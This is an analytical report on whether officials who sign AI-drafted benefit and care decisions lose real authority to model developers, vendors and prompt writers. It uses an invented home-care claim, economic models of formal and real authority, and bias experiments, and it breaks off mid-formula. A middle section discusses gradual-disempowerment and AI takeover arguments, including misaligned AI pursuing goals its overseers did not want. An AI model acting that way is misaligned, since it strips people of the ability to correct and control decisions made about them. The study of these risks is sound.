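# Whether officials who approve AI-drafted decisions hand their authority to the people who design the system

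## How a drafted decision is made, and who has a hand in it

Public agencies decide millions of individual cases a year, including applications for benefits, permits, visas and social care. Traditionally, an official reads the file, applies the rules and signs the letter. Some agencies now use a large language model for part of the reading and writing. This is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting likely next words. The model may summarise the file, write the reasons for a decision or propose the decision itself. In this report, a model draft is any text of this kind that a model writes for an official to use in a case. The approver is the official who has the legal power to decide and who signs the result.

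In England, the adult social care sector already uses generative AI to write individual care plans and care assessments, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026). The department tells providers that a member of staff must review any such plan for accuracy, and concedes that there is little evidence so far that the tools can write truly personal plans. In November 2026 the Department for Education and the health department jointly issued non-statutory guidance for local authorities, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). Other parts of government have also turned to AI, including the Home Office, which has tried similar tools on asylum files.

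### Discretion, and where software moved it

Discretion is the room for judgment that rules leave to whoever applies them. The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). The title refers to schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose front-line staff deal with citizens in person and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that these workers' individual decisions add up to the agency's policy, so policy is made "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers" as well as in legislatures. In one of his smaller examples, prison guards file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which requires a judgment about what counts as a dirty look.

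Lipsky accepted that legislators and senior officials limit the discretion of front-line staff by fixing the level of benefits and the categories of people who can have them. But more rules do not always mean less discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic ones consistently. Staff could also use the rules for their own purposes. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission, and doctors appear to have used this exception for patients they never meant to admit. When a new policy allowed outpatient care, the number of patients classed as awaiting admission at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight from that category to the new programme.

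He expected discretion to last, because many situations are too complicated for programmed instructions and because the public wants both impartiality and compassion for special circumstances. In a later edition of the book he wrote that service work calls for human judgment that no one can program or replace with a machine.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over decisions at the office that awarded student grants in the Netherlands. Its officers once knew their applicants, telephoned them to ask about their studies, and gave women less than men on the theory that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step required the agency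 to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s the officers did little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they were still formally responsible for the assessment. A new law in 1986 removed that role too, and officials then looked at a case only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis called the end point of this development a system-level bureaucracy, an agency in which the people who build the software make the choices that front-line staff used to make. The builders decide which definition the program uses, what a vague term in the statute means in practice, and which databases the program draws on. When the grant agency's programmers translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, they chose one of several interpretations, and it was the agency's policy until an administrative court rejected it.

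*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) extends the earlier account but still limits the claim to "decision factories", large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under if-then rules. By 2014 a computer alone was making 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, and computers decided about 90 per cent of 11 million annual tax returns. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes to the software. They had no power to decide anything, but in practice they steered much of what the agency built. Although ministers and managers kept formal authority, the legal right to decide, and still had to approve each change, much of the real authority, effective control over what is decided, had moved away from them.

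Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite research that challenges this account. It found that staff in automated agencies still had hidden discretion, because they chose how to interpret a form and what to type in. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) tested part of the thesis by surveying 549 inspectors of the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with automated decision support felt they had less discretion, as the thesis predicts. They also followed the rules more closely, but their reduced sense of discretion did not explain this. They paid more attention to the views of colleagues and others, not less as expected. The survey measured how inspectors saw their own work, so it cannot show who controlled the outcomes, but it does suggest that an official's sense of freedom is a poor guide to what the software changes.

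The Dutch account does not cover language models, since the 2020 chapter leaves artificial intelligence aside, and it makes no claims about social work. A language model does not need if-then rules and will write a plausible assessment under a standard as loose as "reasonable needs". It can therefore be used in work that Lipsky thought machines could not take over. Researchers disagree about where the discretion then goes. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, argue that earlier automation moved decisions into system design, whereas agents built on language models exercise discretion themselves. *Why Generative Artificial Intelligence Does Not Survive First Contact with Bureaucracy* (2025), a study of policymaking, places part of the discretion with political leaders who filter what the model produces.

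### One claim for home care, from training to signature

In this invented example, Mrs Hale, who is 81 and lives alone, has asked her council for daily help in the mornings. The council's rule grants daily help to anyone who "cannot reliably wash and dress without assistance". According to a hospital letter in her forty-page file, she "manages with difficulty". A social worker who visited on a good day found her up and dressed. Her daughter has written that on two or three mornings a week her mother never gets out of her dressing gown. An official could honestly decide either way, depending on how they interpret "reliably".

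The system designers (the model developer, the vendor and the prompt writers) have shaped the draft before Mrs Hale applies.

**The model developer** trains the language model by adjusting its internal numbers, first on vast amounts of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers, until the output has the qualities the developer wants. This training also shapes how the model words doubt. If crisp answers got higher ratings, the model may turn "manages with difficulty" into "is able to wash and dress". If cautious answers did, it may write "may need help on some days", which is much closer to a grant. The developer has probably never thought about home care, and the council may not have considered the developer's influence on its decisions. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), written for policymaking but equally relevant here, advise public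 bodies to choose their model and data themselves instead of accepting a provider's defaults.

**The vendor** builds the drafting tool around the model and sells or maintains it. Two of its choices bear on Mrs Hale's case. The first is how the tool searches documents. Many tools cut a long file into passages, score each for relevance and pass only the highest-scoring ones to the model. An email about a dressing gown may score poorly against a query about washing and dressing, and so never reach the model. The second is the layout of the draft. A form with one box for "Can the person dress? Yes/No" has no place to record a condition that comes and goes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* reports that some tools for social workers produce documents already formatted for existing public-sector systems. In a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, a speaker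 described Magic Notes, which records a conversation and turns it into case notes and assessments in custom formats.

Canada's federal employment department uses an AI system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The highlighted details may all be correct, but someone had to decide what "essential" means, a choice that can look minor. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), an analysis of Canada's public register of government AI systems, treats the highlighting as an influence on front-line discretion, even though authority formally stays with people.

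**The prompt writers** are the staff or contractors who write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the tool gives the model before every case. For home care, they might write "List the needs that the evidence confirms" or "List every need that the evidence suggests, and mark the doubtful ones." Under the first instruction, the model could leave out Mrs Hale's bad mornings because only her daughter reports them, but under the second it would include them. Across thousands of claims, either instruction would in effect set a policy on how much to trust relatives, even though it doesn't look like one.

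Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment shows that one line in a system prompt can alter which evidence a model consults. They placed ten models in four simulated public-service workspaces, such as a city's budget round and a hospital's ward planning, and varied only the system prompt. Under open-ended prompts like "Do what you want", the models opened the substantive records in 96.9 per cent of runs and produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7 per cent. Told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but opened those records in only half. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a list of file names would partly satisfy a request to summarise "the files in the directory", so these rates can't be assumed to hold for the tools now on sale.

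Next the model processes the passages and writes the draft. No person chooses at this stage which of Mrs Hale's facts to keep, and the text can vary in ways that no designer intended. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that every answer involves some chance, so the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. One draft might mention the daughter's email and the next might leave it out. A draft can therefore affect the outcome without anyone having steered it. The article adds that polished, confident prose may lead readers to defer to it without enough thought, a tendency known as automation bias.

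**The approver** receives, say, one page. She can compare it with the file, rewrite it, reject it or sign it as it stands. Approving a draft with little or no change is ratification, whether or not she examined it first. How much she can check depends partly on whether the vendor designed the drafts to cite their sources. If each statement links to a page of the file, she can check the sentence about washing in seconds instead of searching forty pages. But the links cover only what the draft contains, so they won't lead her to the missing email. The health department's requirement that staff review plans for accuracy has the same limit, because every sentence can be accurate while the fact that would have won Mrs Hale her help is absent.

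Practice at this last step seems unsettled. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports on interviews about AI transcription tools that the Ada Lovelace Institute held with 39 social workers in 17 councils in England and elsewhere in Britain. The social workers' views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on expert systems, the rule-based decision software of the 1990s, which found that most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support, because officials relied on it too heavily there. A language model that has received half a file also gives incomplete support, but its text reads as though it were complete.

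### What the draft leaves to decide

How much the approver has left to do depends on what she asked the model for. A summary of the file might include Mrs Hale's age and living arrangements, what the hospital wrote and what the social worker saw. She must still interpret "reliably", weigh the hospital letter against the social worker's visit and choose an outcome, but she relies on the facts in the summary to do so.

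A statement of reasons explains why an outcome follows from the facts and the rules. It matters a great deal whether the approver decides before or after the model writes it. If she decides first, the outcome is hers, but she loses the chance to write the reasons herself, which might have shown her that they do not hold. If she reads the model's reasons before making up her mind, she starts with an argument for one side. Reasons were among the first things that Dutch agencies standardised. Zouridis and colleagues note that officers' explanations became stock blocks of text before algorithms took over the decisions.

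A proposed decision states the result, such as refusing the claim or granting seven visits a week. The approver can accept, amend or reject it, so her position is roughly that of the Dutch grant officers in the early 1980s. The labels are not always reliable, however. A draft that the software labels a "summary" is a proposed refusal if it ends with the remark that Mrs Hale's needs appear to be met.

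### Two views of who decides

On one view, the people who write the prompts, sell the tool and train the model are the ones who really make policy, because their choices affect every case, while the approver sees one file at a time and mostly signs. Paulo Carvao, in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy*, warns that when an agency changes its AI vendor, it may also change what the system picks up, downplays or misses. An article in Lawfare describes government AI as combining privatisation with the political power of private vendors, both of which had already weakened the influence of civil servants.

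The opposing view is that officials have always signed text that came from colleagues, templates and guidance, and have remained in charge because they could refuse to sign and had to answer for what they signed. On this view, an AI draft is just more preparatory work. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that carefully designed systems can support the moral agency of individual officials without transferring it to other organisations.

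## The argument in theory: when a signature leaves control with the drafter

The view that designers really make policy does not need a villain or a faulty machine. It is a structural argument, one that explains a result by how the work is arranged and not by anyone's wish for that result. Applied to model drafts, it runs as follows:

1. Approvers ratify most drafts.
2. What the drafts contain depends on choices that the system designers made in advance.
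3. Nobody corrects the combined effect of those choices, because each approver sees only her own cases.
4. The designers therefore set policy, even if none of them means to.

An agency could check the first three steps against its own files, and they may hold in some offices but not others. The fourth step also depends on what it means to set a policy, and it is the most open to dispute.

### Harm without a culprit

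Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing the dangers of AI into misuse by people and accidents in the technology, because both categories look only at the last link in a causal chain. They cite the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

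Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay much the same if any one person behaved differently. This describes approvers fairly well. If one hurried official in Mrs Hale's council began to read every file to the end, her own claimants would benefit, but her colleagues would go on signing the same drafts as before. A prompt writer, however, can alter every draft in the building by rewriting a sentence. The argument about drafts is therefore only partly structural, because designers' control would come from the difference a single designer can make.

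*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), applies similar reasoning to whole societies. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), it describes people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems overtake human experts, with no sudden seizure of power. In a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while they look to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass and how to write them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this could happen through decisions to delegate that may each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

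The Alignment Forum post also contains the fullest reply. It accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but sees no reason why the people with formal power over the state would lose theirs, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something those people did not want. If the systems were aligned, power would be concentrated among a few people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. The post adds that it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, given how flawed people are, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it emerges. Jedlička argues instead that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance and conflict that would slow or reverse the process. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, has since defended it in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin,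 arguing that ordinary competition would produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI were perfectly aligned with its owner.

The point about formal power seems right for a benefits office, and it changes the conclusion. If the department head can have the prompt rewritten, control may move from front-line approvers to the top of the agency but stay within the agency. Competition probably puts less pressure on councils than on companies, although a backlog of claims can also push officials to sign faster.

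Jedlička's point about correction bears on the third step. Claimants appeal and courts overturn decisions, as one court did with the Dutch grant agency's reading of the travel rules. But someone has to notice the problem first. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins, drawing on more than 17 years in British policing, safeguarding and related work, points out that reviewers' corrections to drafts usually go unrecorded. An agency may therefore be unable to tell a reliable tool from one whose errors its staff keep fixing. He wants agencies to log substantive corrections as near misses and to measure how often staff restore missing context or rewrite conclusions. Without such a count, careful approvers in the same office could all be restoring the same missing fact without knowing it.

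### Formal authority and real authority

An official with full power to refuse may still sign most of what she receives, and economists can explain this without assuming she is lazy. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates the options and proposes one. The boss has formal authority throughout, but who has real authority depends on what each of them knows.

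The boss learns what the options are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both probabilities rise with effort. If the boss is informed, she chooses what she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because some options are very bad and choosing blindly would probably be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that she is uninformed multiplied by the chance that he is informed.

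Suppose an approver forms her own view in one case out of five, so E is 0.2, and the drafter is always informed, so e is 1. The drafter then has real authority in 0.8 × 1, or 80 per cent, of cases, although the approver could have overruled the drafter in any of them.

In the model, she checks until the burden of a little more effort would equal its benefit, which is proportional to (1 − αe)B. B is the value to her of her best option, and α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, is the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. If e is 1, being informed is worth half of B to her when α is 0.5, but only a twentieth when α is 0.95. She therefore checks less the more the drafter's choices suit her, which is sensible.

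A heavier workload has the same effect. If the burden of the boss's effort grows quadratically as she takes on more, and nothing else changes, doubling the number of subordinates halves her chance of being informed about any one of them. Aghion and Tirole also show that she investigates for less time when a decision is more urgent, and that if congruence is high enough she approves without looking at all.

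A language model, however, differs from the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, who admits to having learned nothing and recommends doing nothing. A language model that never received the email from Mrs Hale's daughter will still write a full page about Mrs Hale. Its draft may settle the case even though neither the official nor the model had the relevant information. The formula (1 − E)e then understates how often the draft prevails, and the true share is closer to 1 − E.

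An official who loses control to an AI drafter also gets less in return than a boss who loses it to human subordinates. Human subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way, which is why Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation always keeps its boss somewhat overloaded. A language model does not examine a file more carefully because its last ten drafts were approved.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to include an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with a fixed probability q, without effort. A human official chooses how hard to work. Even when she holds the right to decide, she works less as the AI improves, because its proposal is an acceptable fallback. In the simplest version, her chance of being informed is 1 − βq, where β is the fraction of her own best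 result that she gets from the AI's proposal.

In an invented example with β at 0.8, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts her chance of being informed from 60 to 28 per cent. The AI's proposal prevails when the AI is informed and she is not, which happens in 20 per cent of cases before the improvement and 65 per cent after it, although her legal powers stay the same. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with an AI that is worse than the best available, because its staff will then make more effort.

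*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different argument. In its model, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the output, or hand it over without checking. Checking helps only if there are errors to find. In the worked example, the AI gets 65 per cent of tasks right, so 35 outputs in 100 contain an error. At 95 per cent, only 5 would, and the same amount of checking would bring a seventh of the benefit. The worker also loses less from a mistake than the institution does (half as much, in the example), so she may check less than the institution would like. Two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors may fall on either side of a threshold, so that one does the work herself and the other hands all of it over.

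These officials sign because checking isn't worth their while, not because of automation bias, and if the drafts are good they may be right not to check. This supports the opposing view, as does *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models. According to the study, people lose power by deferring to an AI only if they end up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own.

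### Why a 98 per cent approval rate proves nothing

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 drafts and would disagree with 100 of them if she worked through the files. She forms an independent view in only a fifth of cases, picked at random, so she corrects 20 of the 100 and signs the other 80 as drafted. In total, she signs 980 of the 1,000 drafts without a change of substance, an approval rate of 98 per cent.

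Another approver reads every file, disagrees with only 20 drafts and corrects them all, so her approval rate is also 98 per cent. The careless approver has signed 80 decisions that she would have rejected on a proper reading, while the careful one has signed none. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show who is in charge, though people who believe that designers are can quote it as proof of rubber-stamping, and people who believe that officials are can quote it as proof that the drafts are good.

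In discussing how to measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole warned that a count of how often bosses overrule their subordinates misses the proposals that subordinates never made because they expected to lose. Similarly, if approvers spend a month striking out the same sentence, the prompt writers may change the instructions so that it no longer appears. The approval rate then rises because the drafts now reflect what the approvers wanted. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from cases where a boss may deliberately let small matters go and save her interventions for important ones.

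The figure of 20 depends heavily on the assumption that the careless approver picks her cases at random. If the doubtful drafts looked doubtful, she could catch far more with the same effort. A trainee's draft may show signs of doubt, such as a gap in the reasoning or a note in the margin. A polished model draft shows fewer, and Hopkins observes that a reviewer under pressure checks whether the draft reads well, not whether it leaves something out.

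An agency could tell the two approvers apart by giving each enough time to read the files in a sample of cases and decide them before seeing the drafts. In 100 such cases, the careless approver would differ from the draft about ten times and the careful one about twice.

### When the approver knows better and signs anyway

So far the approver has lost control because of what she does not know. An older model from political science shows that better information would not always give it back.

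Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. Only one body, the agenda setter, can propose a figure, and voters either accept it or get a fallback amount set by law. Everyone in the model is fully informed. A voter who would most like to spend 10 units, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to 14 if the fallback is 6, and anything up to 20 if it is zero.

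The worse the fallback, the more the setter gains from making the proposal. Most voters may therefore be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because voting "no" would no longer leave them without any service. Fallbacks can also be arbitrary. In Oregon, the amount a school district could levy without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year.

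Later work suggests that the setter is even more powerful. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, found that a setter who can make a series of proposals gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, if the range of possible policies is rich enough. But Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, had cautioned that his own model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

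An approver who rejects a draft has to write the decision herself from the forty-page file. If the software lets her only accept or reject, and writing the decision takes an afternoon, she is in much the same position as the voter. Usually she can also edit, which leaves the draft much less room to stray from what she would decide. There may also be nobody in the setter's role, since Romer and Rosenthal's setter wants the largest budget that voters will pass, while a prompt writer may have no opinion on how much care Mrs Hale should get. The model shows how far a draft could stray, but not that anyone is pushing it in a particular direction.

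This report's own illustration applies the idea to editing. Suppose that an approver's dissatisfaction with a draft is the square of its distance from her own view, so that small differences hardly bother her and large ones bother her a lot. The burden of changing the draft is c, measured on the same scale, and includes her time and perhaps a form on which she has to justify the change. She corrects the draft only if the squared distance is greater than c, so a draft can be as far as √c from her view and still stand.

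Suppose the official thinks a claimant should have 10 hours of care a week, and c is 4. The square root of 4 is 2, so she signs any draft that gives the claimant between 8 and 12 hours. If the draft gives 8, she signs it even though she knows it is two hours short. If the same thing happens to 10,000 claimants, they lose 20,000 hours of care a week in total.

The designers can move her decisions only so far. A draft of 7 hours is 3 away from her view, and the square of that gap, 9, is more than the 4 at which c is set, so she would change it back to 10 and the designers would have achieved nothing. Making drafts easier to edit helps less than one might hope, since cutting c from 4 to 1 only reduces the largest gap that survives from two hours to one. The total falls by 20,000 hours only because the same prompt or model shifts every draft in the same direction. If half the drafts proposed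 8 hours and the other half 12, many people would get the wrong amount, but the council would provide as much care overall as before.

Aghion and Tirole considered an early version of the editing cost, in which a boss can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost, and so steps in only when a lot is at stake. The closest published model is in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023). Each user wants a particular kind of output, the AI has a default, and the user decides how much effort to spend on steering it. Her dissatisfaction is again the squared distance between what she wants and what she gets. Users who are close enough to the default accept it as it is. Those further away spend some effort, and those furthest away may give up on the AI and do the work themselves. The users who end up furthest from what they wanted are those for whom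 the default is only just good enough, such as the approver who signs for 8 hours.

Castro and colleagues also examined an AI that leans slightly in one direction. The lean hardly reduces the welfare of users as a whole, but it shows up in their output even when they try to correct it. This could explain why the third step of the structural argument might hold in a conscientious office, since no approver loses enough to object. The comparison is imperfect, because the users in the model write to suit their own tastes and are themselves worse off when the output matches those tastes poorly. An approver applies a legal standard, and the claimant goes without the two hours. If anything, the approver has less reason than those users to correct the draft.

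### Counting the decisions that change

A designer's influence on outcomes depends on how many drafts a change affects and on how many of those effects last until the signature:

share of decisions changed = share of drafts changed × survival rate

When a new model or prompt changes the drafts, the survival rate is the share of those changes that remain in the signed decisions. If a new model changes the proposed outcome in 5 per cent of drafts, and 80 per cent of those changes survive, 4 per cent of decisions change. In an agency that decides 100,000 cases, that is 4,000 people.

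Using the approval rate here would be a mistake, because it would hide the difference between the two approvers in the earlier example, who both approved 98 per cent of drafts. If a new prompt had caused every draft they disagreed with, the survival rate of its changes would have been 80 per cent with the careless approver (80 out of 100) and zero with the careful one (none out of 20).

One designer can also alter more drafts than another yet change fewer decisions. Suppose a new model alters 20 per cent of drafts, but so conspicuously that only a tenth of the changes survive approval. It changes 2 per cent of decisions. A reworded line in the prompt alters only 3 per cent of drafts, but few approvers notice the changes and nine tenths survive. It changes 2.7 per cent of decisions, so it has more influence than the new model even though it looks like the smaller intervention.

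The measure counts a change as surviving whether the approver missed it, thought it too much trouble to correct, or came to agree with it. It also does not show whether the changed decisions are better or worse, or how many are refusals and how many are grants. Four thousand changed decisions might all be refusals, or they might be split evenly between the two.

### Whether influence without intention is control

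Suppose the first three steps of the argument hold, and a model developer's routine update changes 4,000 of a council's home care decisions. Has the developer set the council's policy, even if it has never heard of the council? Changing the decisions isn't enough to show that it has, because a storm that closes the office for a week also changes decisions without having any authority over them.

Real authority seems to require someone who could aim at a result and bring it about. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate qualifies because he proposes the project he prefers. So does a law clerk who drafts a judgment hoping for a particular outcome. But an AI draft can be biased toward an outcome that nobody aimed at. Then the approver has lost control and nobody has gained it, which would make the fourth step of the argument false even though the first three are true.

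The political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", and thought it could be tyrannical because no one is left to answer for what it does. Philosophers of technology call a related problem a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person foresaw or controlled its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines government around 2049, when people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". On this view, it is misleading to call the designers the new authors of policy, and it may also be too comforting, because a claimant could at least complain about an author.

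The reply is that a person can set policy by knowingly setting a default, without intending a particular outcome. A legislator who puts an age limit in a statute doesn't know whom it will exclude, but has still made policy. Likewise, the prompt writer who asks for "the needs that the evidence confirms" has never heard of Mrs Hale, but knows that the line will apply to every claim and can change it tomorrow. Castro and colleagues note that AI training may introduce a bias intentionally or unintentionally. In their model, the bias passes into users' work either way, which is why they think AI companies may have considerable influence over what people produce.

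This reply is convincing when applied to prompt writers, who know what the drafts are for. It is fairly convincing for a vendor that puts a single yes/no box on an assessment form, although the vendor may not know how many claimants have needs that come and go. It is much weaker for the model developer, who knows that rewarding crisp answers sets a default for millions of users but could hardly predict how this would affect claims about washing and dressing in one council. The developer influences those claims, possibly a great deal, but has little control over them.

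Designers can also learn about an effect after the fact. Once somebody has measured that the update changes 4,000 decisions and told the people who could reverse it, leaving it in place is a choice. But those people may work at the agency rather than the developer. The agency might be able to return to the old model or add a line to the prompt, and if it knows about the effect and does neither, the policy is the agency's own.

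*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concerns a far larger loss of control, but its definition of effective agency is useful here too. People have effective agency if they can in practice shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. They can depend on a system, or delegate to it for a time, without permanently losing effective agency. By this definition, an approver can lose control of Mrs Hale's case while the agency keeps control of its policy on home care. The agency would lose that control too only if its managers could not see how the drafts were affecting decisions, or could not change whatever was causing the effect.

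## Experiments that change the model or the prompt and keep the case the same

Researchers can measure the share of drafts that a new model or prompt would change without involving officials. They put the same file through two models, or two versions of a prompt, and compare the drafts. The applicant's circumstances can't explain any difference, because they are identical each time. These experiments don't measure the survival rate, which depends on the approvers.

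### Separating a designer's choice from luck

Comparing models or prompts on the same case is difficult because a model's answers also vary by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from real court cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked several models which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, leading models at the time, sometimes named a different winner when given the identical question again, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove chance from the choice of words.

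Suppose a model proposes daily help for Mrs Hale in 60 runs out of 100, and the prompt writers then add a line that has no effect. A researcher who compares one draft from before the change with one from after will see different outcomes 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). She might conclude that the new line reverses almost half of all proposals. To avoid this mistake, she needs to measure the change in the rate over many runs. If a different line raises the rate from 60 to 90 per cent, the prompt writers have moved it by 30 points, and the remaining variation between runs is random and gives nobody control over the outcome. A vendor can choose a setting that increases or reduces this variation, but can't use it to steer claims towards refusal.

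The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt behind its tool for summarising asylum interviews, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026). In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) set out to reconstruct the prompt, sit the interview himself and run the prompt a hundred times to show how the summary changes. Repeated runs of a reconstructed prompt can show how far a summary depends on chance, but not how much the Home Office's own summaries vary, since the real prompt may fix the headings or the length, and the real tool may use different settings. They also don't measure anyone's influence on the summary. To measure that, someone with access to the real prompt would have to compare a hundred runs of it with a hundred runs after changing a line.

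*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes an experiment of this type, although it tested AI models that grade other models' answers, which is far from casework. Two such models answered ten questions under two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, with 20 trials of each question under each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of question and model, the new wording changed the majority answer. Some of those five changes may be due to chance, as an 11–9 majority can easily become 9–11.

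### One set of care records, two developers

The experiment closest to Mrs Hale's situation used real records from a London council. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, took descriptions of older people's needs that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020, and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. He dropped pairs whose sentences differed in more than gendered words, and texts in which gender might properly matter, such as those about domestic violence. That left 617 people with an average age of 82, 361 of them women.

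Four models then summarised both versions of every record at six length settings. Two of them, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came out in 2024, and the other two were benchmark models from 2019. Together they produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs matched on everything but the person's gender.

Rickman first compared the summaries' tone, using two programs, SiEBERT and Regard, that rate how positive or negative a text is. He analysed the scores with a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that gives each record its own starting level, because a bleak record will produce negative summaries whichever model writes them. The regression estimates the separate effects of the model, the person's gender, the combination of the two and the length setting. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men than about women, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.0069 on Regard, and neither gap is plausibly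 due to chance. Llama 3's summaries were more negative about women, by 0.0055 and 0.0021, but gaps that small could be due to chance.

In a service that allocates help by need, a more negative summary probably works in a man's favour. But the gap in tone is small. Removing the limit of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) on summaries changed the SiEBERT score by 0.084, twice as much as gender did with Gemma. The two programs' scores were also barely correlated (0.09), so tone alone is weak evidence.

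Gemma used terms for physical health 15,065 times about men and 14,391 times about women, a difference of almost 5 per cent. It used terms for mental health 8 per cent more often about men. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times against 105. Rickman counted a difference in a single word only if it passed both a test on the totals, corrected for the number of words tested, and a regression that compared the two versions of each record. Dozens of words passed for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Not all of the differences made the men's needs sound greater, since "able" was also more common in the men's summaries and "needs" was more common in the women's.

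Gemma summarised one man's hospital stay as treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but when the patient was a woman, it summarised the same stay as "health complications". Gemma introduced a 78-year-old man as having "a complex medical history" and his female counterpart as living alone in a town house. A search for 54 diagnoses across all the summaries found only 18 that a model had invented, so the gap arose mainly because Gemma left details out of the women's summaries. An official who checked every sentence of a woman's summary against her file would have found little to correct.

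Two models of similar size, released in the same year, treated the same people differently, and a council comparing prices would have had no reason to suspect it. Probably nobody at Google wanted this result, so the choice of model had an effect that perhaps nobody chose. The figures don't describe any tool now on sale, because the models tested were small ones from 2024 that newer models have since replaced, and the texts were under 500 words, whereas real care files can span decades.

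Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) found much less consistency in *Street-Level AI*, a study of homelessness services in St Louis. They gave language models real households' answers to the city's vulnerability questionnaires, had the models compare households two at a time, and combined the results into a ranking of who should get help first. The rankings differed between models, between runs of the same model, and from the city's official scores. If the city changed its model, some households would move up or down the list because of the developer, and others would have moved even if the city had rerun the old model. The models were also worse than the official scores at predicting whom caseworkers had helped, although the scores did not predict this well either.

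### How far a client can move a trained model

A council that dislikes how a model handles doubtful evidence can rewrite the prompt, but the developer's training may limit what a new prompt can achieve. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tries to measure that limit. Park defines the behavioural feasible set as the range of recommendations that a client can realistically get from a model once the developer has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty.

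Park treats a recommendation as a probability. Let p be the share of runs in which a model recommends the more cautious of two options under a neutral prompt, and suppose that p is above one half. To reverse the recommendation, the client has to push the share below one half. The minimum distance, on a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), is

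½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

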